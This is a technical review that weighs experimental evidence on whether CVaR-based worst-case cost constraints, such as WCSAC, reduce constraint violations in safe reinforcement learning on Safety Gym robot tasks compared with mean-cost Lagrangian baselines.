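# Do worst-case cost objectives reduce constraint violations in safe reinforcement learning? The experimental evidence

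## Constrained reinforcement learning, cost tails and the Safety Gym tests

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost, a separate number that rises when the agent does something unsafe, and trains the agent to keep that cost under a limit. Most algorithms apply the limit to the average cost over many runs of a task, but this average can be well under the limit while a small share of runs goes far over it. Since 2021, several research groups have therefore built algorithms that limit the average cost of the worst runs, and have reported fewer breaches of the limit on simulated robot tasks.

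The cause of that improvement is in dispute. A cost limit on the worst runs is stricter than the same limit on the average across all runs, and the algorithms that impose it often also use a more detailed cost predictor. A tighter limit on average cost, or better prediction, might therefore produce the same improvement. The improvement may also depend on features of the simulators, such as known hazards and a cost signal at every step. Results also differ by task. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, found policies that combined safe worst runs with good reward for simulated walking and running robots, but none for robots that steer around hazards.

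### Reward, cost and budget

The usual mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process. At each time step t the agent observes a state s and picks an action a, and the simulator returns a reward r, a cost c and the next state. The agent's policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and its totals are plain sums over its steps:

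R = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1}

C = c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{T−1}

C is the episodic cost. Because the starting state, the policy and the physics may all involve chance, C varies from one episode to the next even when the policy stays fixed. The standard training problem constrains only its expected value:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

The budget d applies to the whole episode, so with d = 25 and a cost of 1 per unsafe step, an agent can average 25 unsafe steps per episode and still satisfy the constraint.

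Designers could instead subtract a fixed penalty for unsafe steps from the reward and train an ordinary agent. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei that introduced Safety Gym, argues against this. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, too large a penalty can stop the agent from learning anything, and nobody can check before training which penalty matches a given safety requirement. A budget states the requirement directly. The paper also notes that the framework could take other constraints, such as limits on the probability of a high total cost or on the expected cost of the worst outcomes, but its benchmark uses the mean cost.

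### How Lagrangian training enforces the budget

Most of the baselines handle the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, an adaptive weight λ on cost:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

Training adjusts the policy to increase this expression and the multiplier to decrease it. The multiplier therefore grows while the mean cost is above d and shrinks, though never below zero, while the mean cost is below d. It acts as a penalty on unsafe steps that adjusts until the agent takes no more of them than the budget allows.

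*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) describes how this works in SAC-Lagrangian, its baseline. The paper proposes an early algorithm with a worst-case constraint to improve on that baseline. One round of SAC-Lagrangian training goes as follows.

1. The agent acts in the simulator and stores each step (state, action, reward, cost, next state) in a memory called the replay buffer.
2. A neural network called the reward critic learns from a sample of stored steps. It estimates Q_r(s, a), the reward to come if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on.
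3. A second network, the safety critic, learns Q_c(s, a), the cost to come, in the same way. Its training target is c + γQ_c(s′, a′): the cost just observed plus the network's own estimate for the next state and action, shrunk by a discount factor γ of 0.99.
4. The policy shifts towards actions with a high value of Q_r − λQ_c, with a small bonus for randomness so that it keeps exploring.
5. The multiplier moves by a small step in proportion to Q_c − d. Predicted cost above the budget raises the price for the next round, and predicted cost below it lowers the price.

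Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Safety-Gymnasium* that a high learning rate for the multiplier makes training oscillate, while a low one slows it down. If the multiplier starts too low, the agent accumulates costs before the penalty takes effect.

Three expected-cost baselines recur in the experiments:

- SAC-Lagrangian adds the safety critic and multiplier to soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards the policy for staying somewhat random. It is off-policy, meaning that it reuses old experience from the buffer, and so it needs fewer interactions with the simulator.
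- PPO-Lagrangian adds a multiplier to proximal policy optimization, which collects a fresh batch of episodes for every round of updates and discards it afterwards. A clipping rule keeps each update from moving the policy far from the one that gathered the data.
- CPO, or constrained policy optimization, has no multiplier that carries over from one round to the next. At each update it solves a small optimisation problem for the best nearby policy that an approximation predicts will meet the budget.

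CPO was the most principled of these in theory but did poorly on Safety Gym. Ray and colleagues trained all their algorithms on 18 tasks, with three random seeds each, and reported the results relative to plain PPO, which ignores cost. PPO-Lagrangian earned 24% of PPO's reward and had 2.6% of its excess cost over the budget, while CPO earned 78% of the reward and had 59% of the excess. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's poor results to approximation errors in its updates.

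A new algorithm's margin over CPO or PPO-Lagrangian depends partly on which implementation of the baseline it is compared with. Ji and colleagues compared their own implementations with older ones on a single navigation task, PointGoal1. CPO's mean cost was 1.10 times the budget in their code and 1.99 times in OpenAI's, while PPO-Lagrangian's was 1.50 times the budget in their code and 0.77 times in OpenAI's.

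### Why a limit on the mean permits bad episodes

Tetteh and Fleming give a simple example. A policy runs for 100 episodes, incurring no cost in 90 of them and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean episodic cost is 10, well below the budget of 25, yet one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. Lagrangian training does not correct this, because the multiplier update depends only on the mean cost minus the budget. Here that difference is −15, so the multiplier falls and the penalty on cost shrinks. A policy that incurred a cost of exactly 10 in every episode would produce the same update.

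A limit on mean cost can also allow frequent violations, meaning episodes whose cost exceeds the budget. Yang and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which each move earns a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, with a budget of d = 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has a mean cost of 1.8, which is within the limit, but it moves twice in 81% of episodes and so exceeds the budget in those. A measure of tail risk has to distinguish this case, where the excess is common but tiny (2 against 1.95), from the first example, where it was rare and large.

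Two statistics from finance describe the bad end of a cost distribution. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of episodic cost, so that F(x) is the probability of a cost of x or less, and let α be the fraction of worst episodes under study. Value at risk is the cost at the edge of that fraction:

VaR_α = F⁻¹(1 − α), the smallest x for which F(x) ≥ 1 − α

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost inside the fraction:

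CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

Here, CVaR_α is the mean cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. CVaR_0.1 averages the worst tenth, CVaR_0.5 averages the worst half, and CVaR_1 is the ordinary mean, so a smaller α makes the objective more cautious. Yang et al. and Tetteh and Fleming use this convention. Other authors label CVaR by the fraction of episodes left out, so their CVaR at level 0.9 is CVaR_0.1 here.

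In the 90/10 example, CVaR_0.1 is 100. VaR_0.1 is the 90th percentile of cost, which is 0 because exactly 90% of episodes have zero cost, while VaR_0.05 is 100. VaR gives the cost at which the tail begins but not how large the costs beyond that point are, which is the main reason to prefer CVaR when the size of the bad episodes matters.

Yang and colleagues define CVaR as the expected cost given that cost is at least VaR_α. This matches the integral for a smooth distribution, such as the bell curve their safety critic assumes, but not for the 90/10 policy. That policy's VaR is 0 and every episode costs at least 0, so the conditional average covers all 100 episodes and comes to 10. Episodic costs on robot tasks are often whole numbers with many zeros, so the integral is the safer definition for them. With 100 test episodes, it is the average of the ten largest costs, which is how Tetteh and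 Fleming compute it.

With the same limit d, a tail constraint is always at least as strict as a mean constraint, and usually much stricter. CVaR_α is never below the mean or VaR_α, so a policy with CVaR_0.1 ≤ 25 has a mean cost of at most 25 and exceeds 25 in at most 10% of episodes. Since costs are never negative, CVaR_α also cannot exceed the mean divided by α. A policy with a mean cost of exactly 25 could therefore have a CVaR_0.1 as high as 250, if all its cost fell in the worst tenth of episodes.

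The CVaR that an algorithm controls in training often differs from the CVaR of complete episodes. A distributional safety critic predicts the distribution of future cost, rather than only its mean, from a given state and action, and it discounts later costs. An agent that incurs an average cost of 0.025 per step has an undiscounted total of 25 over 1,000 steps, but a discounted total of about 2.5 with γ = 0.99. The critic's estimates can also be acceptable for each decision and still imply the wrong total cost for the episode. Checking whether the tail is within budget requires running complete episodes after training and summing their costs without discounting.

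### The robot tasks

OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019. The release post, *Safety Gym* (2019), describes it as a suite for measuring progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they train. It runs on MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and has 18 tasks with constraints and 9 without, for debugging. Every task puts one of three robots on a flat area scattered with objects. Point moves in two dimensions, with one control for driving and one for turning. Car has two independently driven wheels that it must coordinate to go straight or turn. Doggo walks on four legs.

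In Goal tasks the robot travels to a marked circle, and a new circle appears elsewhere each time it arrives. In Button tasks it must touch whichever of several buttons is lit. In Push tasks it must move a box to a target. The reward includes a bonus for progress towards the target, so the agent can start learning before it first completes a task.

Hazards are circles on the ground that the robot can drive through, but it incurs cost for as long as it stays inside one. Vases are light objects that the robot must not touch or move. Gremlins move on their own, and the robot must keep out of their path. In button tasks, pressing the wrong button also incurs cost. By default, each unsafe interaction has a cost of 1 per step. Ray and colleagues cap the total at 1 per step, whereas Tetteh and Fleming describe the navigation cost in the newer suite as a sum over the types of violation, so a single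 step can cost more than 1.

Environment names combine the robot, task and difficulty level. PointGoal1 has the Point robot, the Goal task, a moderate number of hazards and one vase that the robot can hit without incurring a cost. PointGoal2 has more hazards, and hitting its vases does incur a cost. PointButton1 contains hazards, gremlins and wrong buttons.

The agent senses motion through an accelerometer, a gyroscope and similar instruments, and senses objects through a simulated lidar, a ring of readings around the robot. By default, the simulator fills in the readings for each direction by looping over the objects of one kind instead of tracing light rays. Each kind of object has its own ring, so the agent doesn't have to work out whether a nearby object is a hazard or a goal. Every episode begins with a new random layout, which prevents the agent from memorising a route. Ray and colleagues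 ran episodes of 1,000 steps with d = 25, and both numbers became common defaults.

In 2023, Ji and colleagues, a group led from Peking University, published Safety-Gymnasium, which rebuilt Safety Gym after the software linking it to MuJoCo lost support. They kept the old robots and tasks, adjusted Point and Car to stop them from shaking, and added new robots. They also added velocity tasks without obstacles, in which a simulated body such as HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), Hopper (a single leg), Walker2d or Ant earns reward for moving fast and incurs a cost of 1 on each step above a speed limit. The limit applies to forward speed for most of these bodies, but to speed in any direction across the plane for Ant.

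The two families pose very different problems, and the mean costs in the 2023 benchmark already show it:

| Task | PPO, no constraint: return | PPO: mean cost | PPO-Lagrangian: return | PPO-Lagrangian: mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.3 | 48.2 | 12.5 | 37.6 |
| PointButton1 | 26.1 | 151.4 | 5.8 | 33.0 |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 7,014 | 933.2 | 3,025 | 0.0 |
| Ant velocity | 5,900 | 943.6 | 3,222 | 5.4 |

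An unconstrained HalfCheetah breaks the speed limit on more than nine steps in ten. Adding the constraint reduces that to zero but also removes somewhat over half the reward. The unconstrained agent is much less unsafe on the Point tasks, yet PPO-Lagrangian still ends above the cost limit of 25 there, even after losing half or more of its reward. Ji and colleagues link the difficulty to randomness, noting that performance fluctuates during training on the navigation tasks, where layouts are shuffled, and stabilizes on the velocity tasks. Their statement that all the constrained algorithms met the limit on the velocity tasks is slightly too strong, since their own results include a mean cost of 59.9 for TRPO-Lagrangian, a close relative of PPO-Lagrangian, on the Humanoid body.

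### What papers report as safety

Claims of "fewer violations" are based on several different measures. The next table applies them to two invented policies, each run for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, with a cost of 0 or 1 per step and a budget of 25. Policy A is the 90/10 example. Policy B incurs a cost of 30 in every episode.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean episodic cost | 10 | 30 |
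| Share of episodes over budget | 10% | 100% |
| CVaR_0.1 | 100 | 30 |
| Cost rate (total cost ÷ total steps) | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Violations, counted in episodes | 10 | 100 |
| Cost events, counted in steps | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Policy A is safer by every measure except CVaR_0.1. Which policy is preferable depends on whether one episode with a cost of 100 is much worse than three or four with a cost of 30 each, which can't be determined by simulation.

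Researchers usually measure mean cost, the share of episodes over budget and CVaR by running the trained policy for a fixed number of test episodes. Mean cost and CVaR can differ widely. In three CPO runs on PointGoal1, Tetteh and Fleming measured a mean cost of 19, which was within budget, and a CVaR_0.1 of 139. CVaR also takes more data to estimate precisely than the mean, because CVaR_0.1 averages only the ten highest-cost episodes out of 100.

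Cost rate and total violations cover the whole training run, including the early period before the agent has learned anything. Ray and colleagues preferred the cost rate because it counts all unsafe steps, including those within budget, and allows comparison between runs of different length. With d = 25 and 1,000-step episodes, a run that complies on average has a rate of at most 0.025. Over the 10 million training steps they gave the Point and Car robots, that rate allows 250,000 units of cost. They conceded that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady one. Because the rate is an average, it is also insensitive to the tails of the cost distribution.

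Total violations are harder to compare across papers because some count episodes over budget and others count every entry into an unsafe state. The total also grows with the length of training, so an algorithm that learns in fewer steps will record fewer violations even if its violation rate per step is the same.

These numbers are hard to interpret without the reward. In Ji and colleagues' benchmark, plain PPO earned a return of 42 on DoggoGoal2, a Goal task for the four-legged robot. Seven of the eight constrained algorithms had a mean cost of exactly zero on that task, but their returns were below 0.1. The robots avoided the hazards and did almost none of the task. Tetteh and Fleming therefore compare safety at held return, meaning between policies that earn about the same reward on the same task.

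## The case for tail constraints: worst-case soft actor-critic

The tail constraint itself may explain the reported gains. Yang and colleagues reason that a limit on mean cost ignores how widely costs vary between episodes. If two policies both meet the limit, training selects the one with more reward, even if its costs vary more. Yang and colleagues therefore propose limiting CVaR instead.

In their two-step problem, which has a budget of 1.95, the policy that moves with probability 0.9 exceeds the budget in 81% of episodes, but a critic that predicts only mean cost never predicts a total above it. If the agent moves first, the predicted total is 1.9, which is the 1 just incurred plus the 0.9 expected at the next step. If it stays put, the predicted total is 0.9. Both are under 1.95, so the multiplier falls.

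A tail constraint rules this policy out. The effect is easiest to calculate for policies that always move at the first step and move again with probability q. Such a policy costs 2 with probability q and 1 otherwise, so for q ≤ α its CVaR_α is 1 + q/α. A limit of 1.95 then allows q up to 0.95α:

| Constraint | Largest q allowed | Episodes over budget | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost ≤ 1.95 | 0.95 | 95% | 1.95 |
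| CVaR_0.5 ≤ 1.95 | 0.475 | 47.5% | 1.475 |
| CVaR_0.1 ≤ 1.95 | 0.095 | 9.5% | 1.095 |

Both violations and reward fall. The example shows that a mean constraint can be a poor guide to violations, but not that a tail constraint is needed to fix this. Within this family of policies, a limit of 1.095 on the mean would allow the same q as the CVaR_0.1 limit.

### A safety critic with a mean and a variance

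Yang and colleagues built worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC) on this argument. It is SAC-Lagrangian with a different safety critic. SAC-Lagrangian's critic predicts only the mean of the discounted future cost. WCSAC's critic models that cost as a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean Q and variance V, and predicts each with a separate neural network.

Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, had already built a critic of this kind for simulated driving. Their agent had no separate cost. It lost 50 points of reward for a collision, and they trained it to maximise the mean reward of its worst outcomes. They had first tried raising the collision penalty, for example to 1,000 points, but the cars then often did not attempt the turn or merge. WCSAC applies the same mathematics to a cost with a budget.

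The mean network learns as in SAC-Lagrangian, from the relation Q(s, a) = c + γE[Q(s′, a′)]. The variance network learns from a similar relation:

V(s, a) = c² + 2γc E[Q(s′, a′)] + γ² E[V(s′, a′)] + γ² E[Q(s′, a′)²] − Q(s, a)²

This follows from writing the future cost as C = c + γC′, where C′ is the cost from the next step onwards. Squaring C and taking the average gives the first four terms, since the average of C′² from a given next step is V(s′, a′) + Q(s′, a′)². Subtracting Q(s, a)² turns the average square into a variance. When the mean network satisfies its own relation exactly, most of the terms cancel:

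V(s, a) = γ² (E[V(s′, a′)] + Var[Q(s′, a′)])

The variance of an action's future cost is the average variance left after the next step plus the variance in predicted cost across the possible next states, both discounted. An action has high variance if it might lead to either a safe state or a dangerous one.

Training moves each network's prediction towards a target computed from the right-hand side of its relation. The training error is the squared difference between the predicted and target means for the mean network, and between the predicted and target standard deviations for the variance network. Both errors come from the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to shift to match another and takes this form for two bell curves.

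The bell-curve assumption gives CVaR directly from the two predictions:

CVaR_α = Q + (φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α) × √V

Here φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The fraction in brackets is the number of standard deviations to add to the mean. It is about 0.20 for α = 0.9, 0.80 for α = 0.5 and 1.75 for α = 0.1. At α = 1 it is zero, so WCSAC reduces to SAC-Lagrangian. Tang and colleagues print this coefficient as φ(α)/Φ(α), which would be only 0.74 at α = 0.1. The WCSAC version is correct when α is a fraction of outcomes.

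In the two-step problem without discounting, the predicted cost after a first move has a mean of 1.9 and a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so its standard deviation is 0.3. The formula gives a CVaR of 1.96 for α = 0.9, 2.14 for α = 0.5 and 2.43 for α = 0.1. All three are above the budget of 1.95, so they raise the multiplier for this action, whereas the mean alone lowered it. But an episode in this problem can't cost more than 2, so the two higher estimates are impossible. They arise because the formula assumes a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, and the error here is on the side of caution.

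### How the estimate changes training

WCSAC uses CVaR_α in both places where SAC-Lagrangian uses the predicted mean cost. The policy minimises

E[β log π(a|s) − Q_r(s, a) + λ CVaR_α(s, a)]

where β is the weight on randomness. The multiplier λ minimises

E[λ(d − CVaR_α(s, a))]

and so rises when the average predicted CVaR is above the budget. The agent can now reduce its penalty either by lowering its mean cost or by making its cost more predictable. With α = 0.1, reducing the standard deviation by 1 is worth as much as reducing the mean by 1.75.

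Yang and colleagues define a safe policy as one whose predicted CVaR stays within the budget at every step, but the procedure enforces a different constraint because the multiplier responds to an average over steps sampled from the replay buffer. Suppose half of all starting positions always lead to a cost of 0 and the other half to a cost of 20. The cost is certain once the start is known, so the variance is zero and the average predicted CVaR across starts is 10 for every α, whereas the CVaR_0.5 of complete episodes is 20. WCSAC responds directly to the uncertainty that remains from a given state onwards, but much less to differences between low-cost and high-cost starts.

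The other difference comes from discounting. The critic predicts discounted cost, so the algorithm needs a discounted budget to compare it with. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, the journal version of the work, give the conversion:

discounted budget = d × (1 − γᵀ) / ((1 − γ) × T_max)

where T is the episode's length and T_max is its maximum length. For a budget of 15, 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, the result is 1.5. The formula assumes that cost accumulates evenly over the episode, which the authors acknowledge isn't strictly correct. A robot that spends 15 consecutive steps in a hazard uses exactly its budget, but at the first of those steps its discounted cost is about 14, more than nine times the converted limit. Seen from 300 steps earlier, the same crossing has a discounted cost of about 0.7, less than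 half the limit. The trained constraint can therefore be stricter or looser than the nominal budget, depending on when costs occur and which steps the algorithm samples.

### The quantile critic and the SpyGame experiments

A Gaussian with the right mean and variance can still have the wrong tail. The 90/10 policy from the earlier example has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. The Gaussian formula puts its CVaR_0.1 at 63, but the true value is 100. At α = 0.5 the formula overestimates, giving 34 when the true value is 20. Underestimating is more dangerous, because the multiplier can then fall while the true CVaR is over budget.

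The journal version therefore adds a second kind of safety critic, an implicit quantile network. It takes a state, an action and a fraction τ between 0 and 1, and returns the cost that future outcomes stay below with probability τ. With τ = 0.5 it returns the median cost, and with τ = 0.95 the cost that only one outcome in twenty exceeds. Since τ can take any value in that range, a single network describes the whole cost distribution without assuming its shape.

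Training it takes three steps:

1. The algorithm draws two random fractions, τ and τ′, for a stored step with cost c.
2. It computes the error δ = c + γC_τ′(s′, a′) − C_τ(s, a), where C_τ is the network's output for fraction τ. A positive error means that the prediction was lower than the target.
3. It weights the error by τ if δ is positive and by 1 − τ if δ is negative, then adjusts the network to reduce the weighted error.

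With τ = 0.9, underestimates count nine times as much as overestimates, so the output settles near the value that 90% of the targets fall below. To estimate CVaR_α, the algorithm samples several values of τ between 1 − α and 1 and averages the network's outputs for them.

Yang and colleagues note that the Huber loss, a smoothed error they use to make training easier, can bias the predicted distribution, especially at high values of τ. A tail constraint depends on those values. The paper cites a published correction but leaves testing it to later work.

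They compared the two critics in SpyGame, a toy problem in which a spy chooses a level of risk a between 0 and 1 on each mission. The reward is the information gathered, drawn uniformly from the range −0.25 + a to 0.75 + a + 0.5a². The cost is the traces left behind, drawn uniformly from 0.5a to 1.5a. Greater risk therefore brings more information, more traces and more variation in both.

In the first variant, Spy-Unimodal, every spy completes 100 missions, and the budget is 25. Total cost is the sum of many independent amounts, so its distribution is close to a bell curve. In the second, Spy-Bimodal, the game ends after five missions unless the average reward per mission exceeds 0.15, and the budget is 15. Some spies retire early with few traces and the rest continue, so the cost distribution has two peaks. Yang and colleagues trained small networks for 30,000 steps and ran each final policy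 for 10,000 episodes, far more than in any of their robot tests.

With an ordinary mean constraint, both critics came close to the budget in both variants. With a CVaR_0.1 constraint, both stayed within budget in Spy-Unimodal, where the Gaussian critic was more cautious than necessary. In Spy-Bimodal, the quantile critic stayed within budget and the Gaussian critic exceeded it. Spy-Bimodal was also tested across a range of α, with five training runs at each value. The Gaussian critic stayed within budget for α between 0.7 and 1, but exceeded it by increasing amounts as α fell further. The quantile critic stayed within budget throughout, but its margin widened at low α, so reward was lower than the budget allowed.

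The authors conclude that the Gaussian critic underestimates the tail when costs have two peaks, but this explanation is incomplete under their published rules. Even a spy who takes no risk, and earns the least on average, fails the check after five missions only about 22% of the time. If 22% of careers end at almost no cost and the rest have similar high costs, a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance overestimates CVaR_0.1 by about 50%. Errors in the learned mean or variance therefore probably contributed to the underestimate. The experiment is still good evidence that the Gaussian critic can miss a tail limit that the quantile critic meets, and the journal version reports the same pattern on two Safety Gym tasks.

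### The 2021 robot experiment

The original paper tested only the Gaussian critic. Yang and colleagues used two navigation tasks for Safety Gym's Point robot, with hazards as the only source of cost. StaticEnv has one hazard and a goal in fixed positions, and only the robot's starting position changes. The researchers also subtracted 0.2 from the reward at each step in this task to encourage short routes. DynamicEnv has several hazards and draws new positions for them and the goal in every episode.

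They set a budget of 15 and a maximum episode length of 1,000 steps, and trained each agent for 3 million steps with three random seeds. The agents were WCSAC with α = 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the expected-cost baselines SAC-Lagrangian and CPO, and plain SAC, which ignores cost. After training, they ran 100 test episodes per seed in StaticEnv. The results for these 300 episodes, with a random policy for comparison, were:

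| Agent | Mean return | Mean cost | CVaR_0.9 | CVaR_0.5 | CVaR_0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC (no constraint) | 0.97 | 21.7 | 24.1 | 42.8 | 56.5 |
| CPO | 0.84 | 16.3 | 18.1 | 32.5 | 58.3 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.27 | 14.3 | 15.9 | 28.6 | 141.8 |
| WCSAC-0.9 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 8.4 | 31.4 |
| WCSAC-0.5 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 17.9 |
| WCSAC-0.1 | −0.43 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 14.3 |
| Random policy | −20.10 | 49.1 | 54.5 | 98.1 | 431.6 |

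As the argument against mean constraints predicts, SAC-Lagrangian's mean cost was just within the budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged more than nine times the budget. Each version of WCSAC kept the CVaR it constrained within the limit. Only WCSAC-0.1 had a CVaR_0.1 below 15, and that value was a tenth of SAC-Lagrangian's.

The loss in reward was small. Each extra step in StaticEnv loses 0.2, so the gap of 1.40 between plain SAC and WCSAC-0.1 equals seven extra steps per episode. WCSAC-0.9 earned more reward than SAC-Lagrangian and had lower costs on every measure. However, all three versions of WCSAC had mean costs far below 15, so a much stricter limit on the mean might have achieved something similar.

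In the table, plain SAC, which has no safety constraint, had a CVaR_0.1 of 56.5 and CPO had 58.3, while SAC-Lagrangian had 141.8. The argument explains how a mean constraint can leave a bad tail in place, but it does not predict a tail 2.5 times as large as with no constraint. WCSAC-0.1's CVaR_0.1 was 90% lower than SAC-Lagrangian's and 75% lower than plain SAC's.

The likely reason is a few very bad SAC-Lagrangian episodes. The worst 30 of its 300 test episodes contain about 99% of its total cost. Five episodes with around 850 steps each inside the hazard would produce that total. The paper's plots of robot paths show that early in training the SAC-Lagrangian agent could get stuck in the hazard before reaching the goal. Some of that behaviour may have persisted to the end of training, perhaps in only one of the three runs. If so, the 141.8 is due as much to a training failure as to the choice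 of constraint.

The form of the improvement also varied with α. WCSAC-0.9 exceeded the budget in about the same share of test episodes as SAC-Lagrangian, but its violations were smaller. With WCSAC-0.5 and WCSAC-0.1, violations were both smaller and less frequent. The robot's paths were consistent with this. Plain SAC drove straight through the hazard, while SAC-Lagrangian, CPO and WCSAC-0.9 cut through part of it to save time. WCSAC-0.5 took a more cautious path, and WCSAC-0.1 kept its distance from the hazard.

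Yang and colleagues plotted average return, average cost and cost rate during training in both tasks. Every agent learned to reach the goal. Plain SAC had the best and steadiest return but stayed over budget. SAC-Lagrangian and all the WCSAC versions finished within budget, and WCSAC took fewer costly steps with a lower α. Yang and colleagues wrote in their preprint that CPO also met the constraint, but in the published version they wrote that it did not, which agrees with CPO's mean test cost of 16.3.

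During training, WCSAC-0.9 performed much like SAC-Lagrangian, as expected from its small coefficient of 0.20, but in the tests its mean cost was less than a third of SAC-Lagrangian's. A few extreme episodes can move the mean that much, which is a reason to treat the exact ratios in the table with caution. The paper also gives no tail measurements for DynamicEnv, where the training curves show only averages, so its direct evidence about worst episodes comes from a single task with one fixed hazard.

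### Later tests by another group

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, provide a larger comparison. The group, from IBM Research Ireland and Trinity College Dublin, used WCSAC as a baseline for an algorithm of its own. They trained each agent with ten seeds on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, with a budget of 10 and episodes of 400 steps, and ran 100 test episodes per seed:

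| Task | Agent | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR_0.5 | CVaR_0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 | 31.0 |
| PointGoal1 | WCSAC-0.5 | 33.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 11.9 |
| PointGoal1 | WCSAC-0.25 | 32.1 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 10.6 |
| PointButton1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 14.6 | 19.7 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| PointButton1 | WCSAC-0.5 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 11.9 | 16.5 |
| PointButton1 | WCSAC-0.25 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 8.3 | 11.4 |

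On PointGoal1, WCSAC-0.5 reduced the average cost of the worst half of episodes by about two thirds and reward by 4%. This is better evidence than the StaticEnv table that WCSAC lowers tail costs, because the layouts change from episode to episode and, with ten seeds, a single failed run is a much less likely explanation. However, only WCSAC-0.5 on PointGoal1 satisfied the constraint it trained on, while the other three cases slightly exceeded theirs.

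SAC-Lagrangian also exceeded its cost budget of 10, with mean costs of 15.5 and 19.7. WCSAC was therefore compared with a baseline that was unsafe even on average, rather than one that met the mean limit but had a bad tail. McCarthy and colleagues also changed WCSAC before testing it. They noted that the original can fail to meet its constraint in complex tasks, so they used a different approximation of CVaR and five safety critics.

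McCarthy and colleagues also tested the modified WCSAC on CityLearn, a simulation in which an agent keeps a building at a comfortable temperature through random power cuts. With α = 0.05, the average cost of the worst month-long episodes fell from 861 for SAC-Lagrangian to 700, within the limit of 720. Mean reward, which is negative here because it measures demand on the electricity grid, dropped from −606 to −1,418. The tail constraint had little effect on performance during the power cuts, the rare event they had chosen the task to test. The building was outside its temperature band for 70% of the time during cuts, compared with 73% for SAC-Lagrangian, and the share of energy demand left unmet rose from 61% to 66%.

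Their clearest test of the argument for tail constraints is GuardedMaze, a small grid with two routes to a goal. The long route always costs 4. The short route earns more reward and usually costs 2, but it costs 20 when a guard is present, and the agent can't see in advance whether there is one. The budget is 5. With a guard in 10% of episodes, the short route has a mean cost of 3.8, so any limit on mean cost that allows the long route also allows the short one. Tightening that limit therefore can't make the agent choose the long route, but a CVaR_0.05 limit of 5 can. With a guard in 15% of episodes, the short route's mean cost is 4.7, and a mean limit between 4 and 4.7 would also rule it out.

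SAC-Lagrangian took the short route in all ten runs at each guard probability, 15% and 10%. The original WCSAC learned the long route in six of ten runs at 15% and three of ten at 10%. McCarthy and colleagues found that it could settle into a policy that took neither route, which they attribute to overestimating the long route's cost and exploring too little. Their own algorithm keeps WCSAC's tail constraint but tries uncertain actions more readily during training. It learned the long route in all ten runs at 15% and eight of ten at 10%, so WCSAC's failures came mainly from how it explored, and the tail constraint favoured the correct route.

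## The case from other algorithms: PPO, trust-region and extreme-value methods

WCSAC's gains might depend on soft actor-critic, the algorithm it extends. Other groups have added tail constraints to PPO and to relatives of CPO, and they also report safer behaviour. Their experiments replicate WCSAC's only in part, because each algorithm limits a different quantity: the lowest returns, the worst single steps, the spread of episodic cost, or a high quantile of that cost. SDAC is the only one of these algorithms tested with both a count of episodes over budget and a comparison of tail and mean constraints in the same algorithm.

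### Limits on the worst returns and the worst steps

Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, added a CVaR constraint to PPO. Their algorithm, CPPO, has no cost signal. It constrains the return, requiring the worst fraction α of episodes to earn at least β on average. (Their α is 1 − α in the notation used here.)

They wanted policies that keep working when the robot's physics or sensor readings differ from those in training. They prove that a change in physics alters the expected return by at most

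(2γ / (1 − γ)) × D × V

where D, between 0 and 1, measures how far the change shifts the probabilities of the next state, and V is the gap in expected return between the best and worst states. A similar bound holds for errors in the observations. With γ = 0.99 the first factor is 198, so the bound is informative only for very small changes, but it gives a reason to improve the worst states and so narrow V. Ying and colleagues considered the single worst state too pessimistic a target and too hard to estimate, so they constrain the returns of the worst episodes instead.

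CPPO finds those episodes with an extra parameter, η, which is a running estimate of the return that separates the worst fraction from the rest. Each round of training has five steps.

1. The agent runs a batch of N episodes with its current policy.
2. η moves up if fewer than a fraction α of the episodes earned less than η, and down if more did.
3. The policy takes an ordinary PPO step, plus a correction that makes the actions in episodes below η less likely. The correction is proportional to λ(η − R)/α, so the worst episodes count most.
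4. The multiplier λ rises if the worst fraction earned less than β on average, and falls otherwise.
5. The algorithm resets β to the mean return of the worst K episodes in the batch, where K/N is larger than α.

Because of the last step, CPPO never enforces a fixed safety standard. If α is 0.1 and K/N is 0.2, the mean return of the worst tenth of episodes must be at least as high as that of the worst fifth in the previous round. Within any round, the worst fifth's mean is never lower than the worst tenth's, so an unchanged policy will normally fail the constraint, and the multiplier will keep rising until the worst returns improve.

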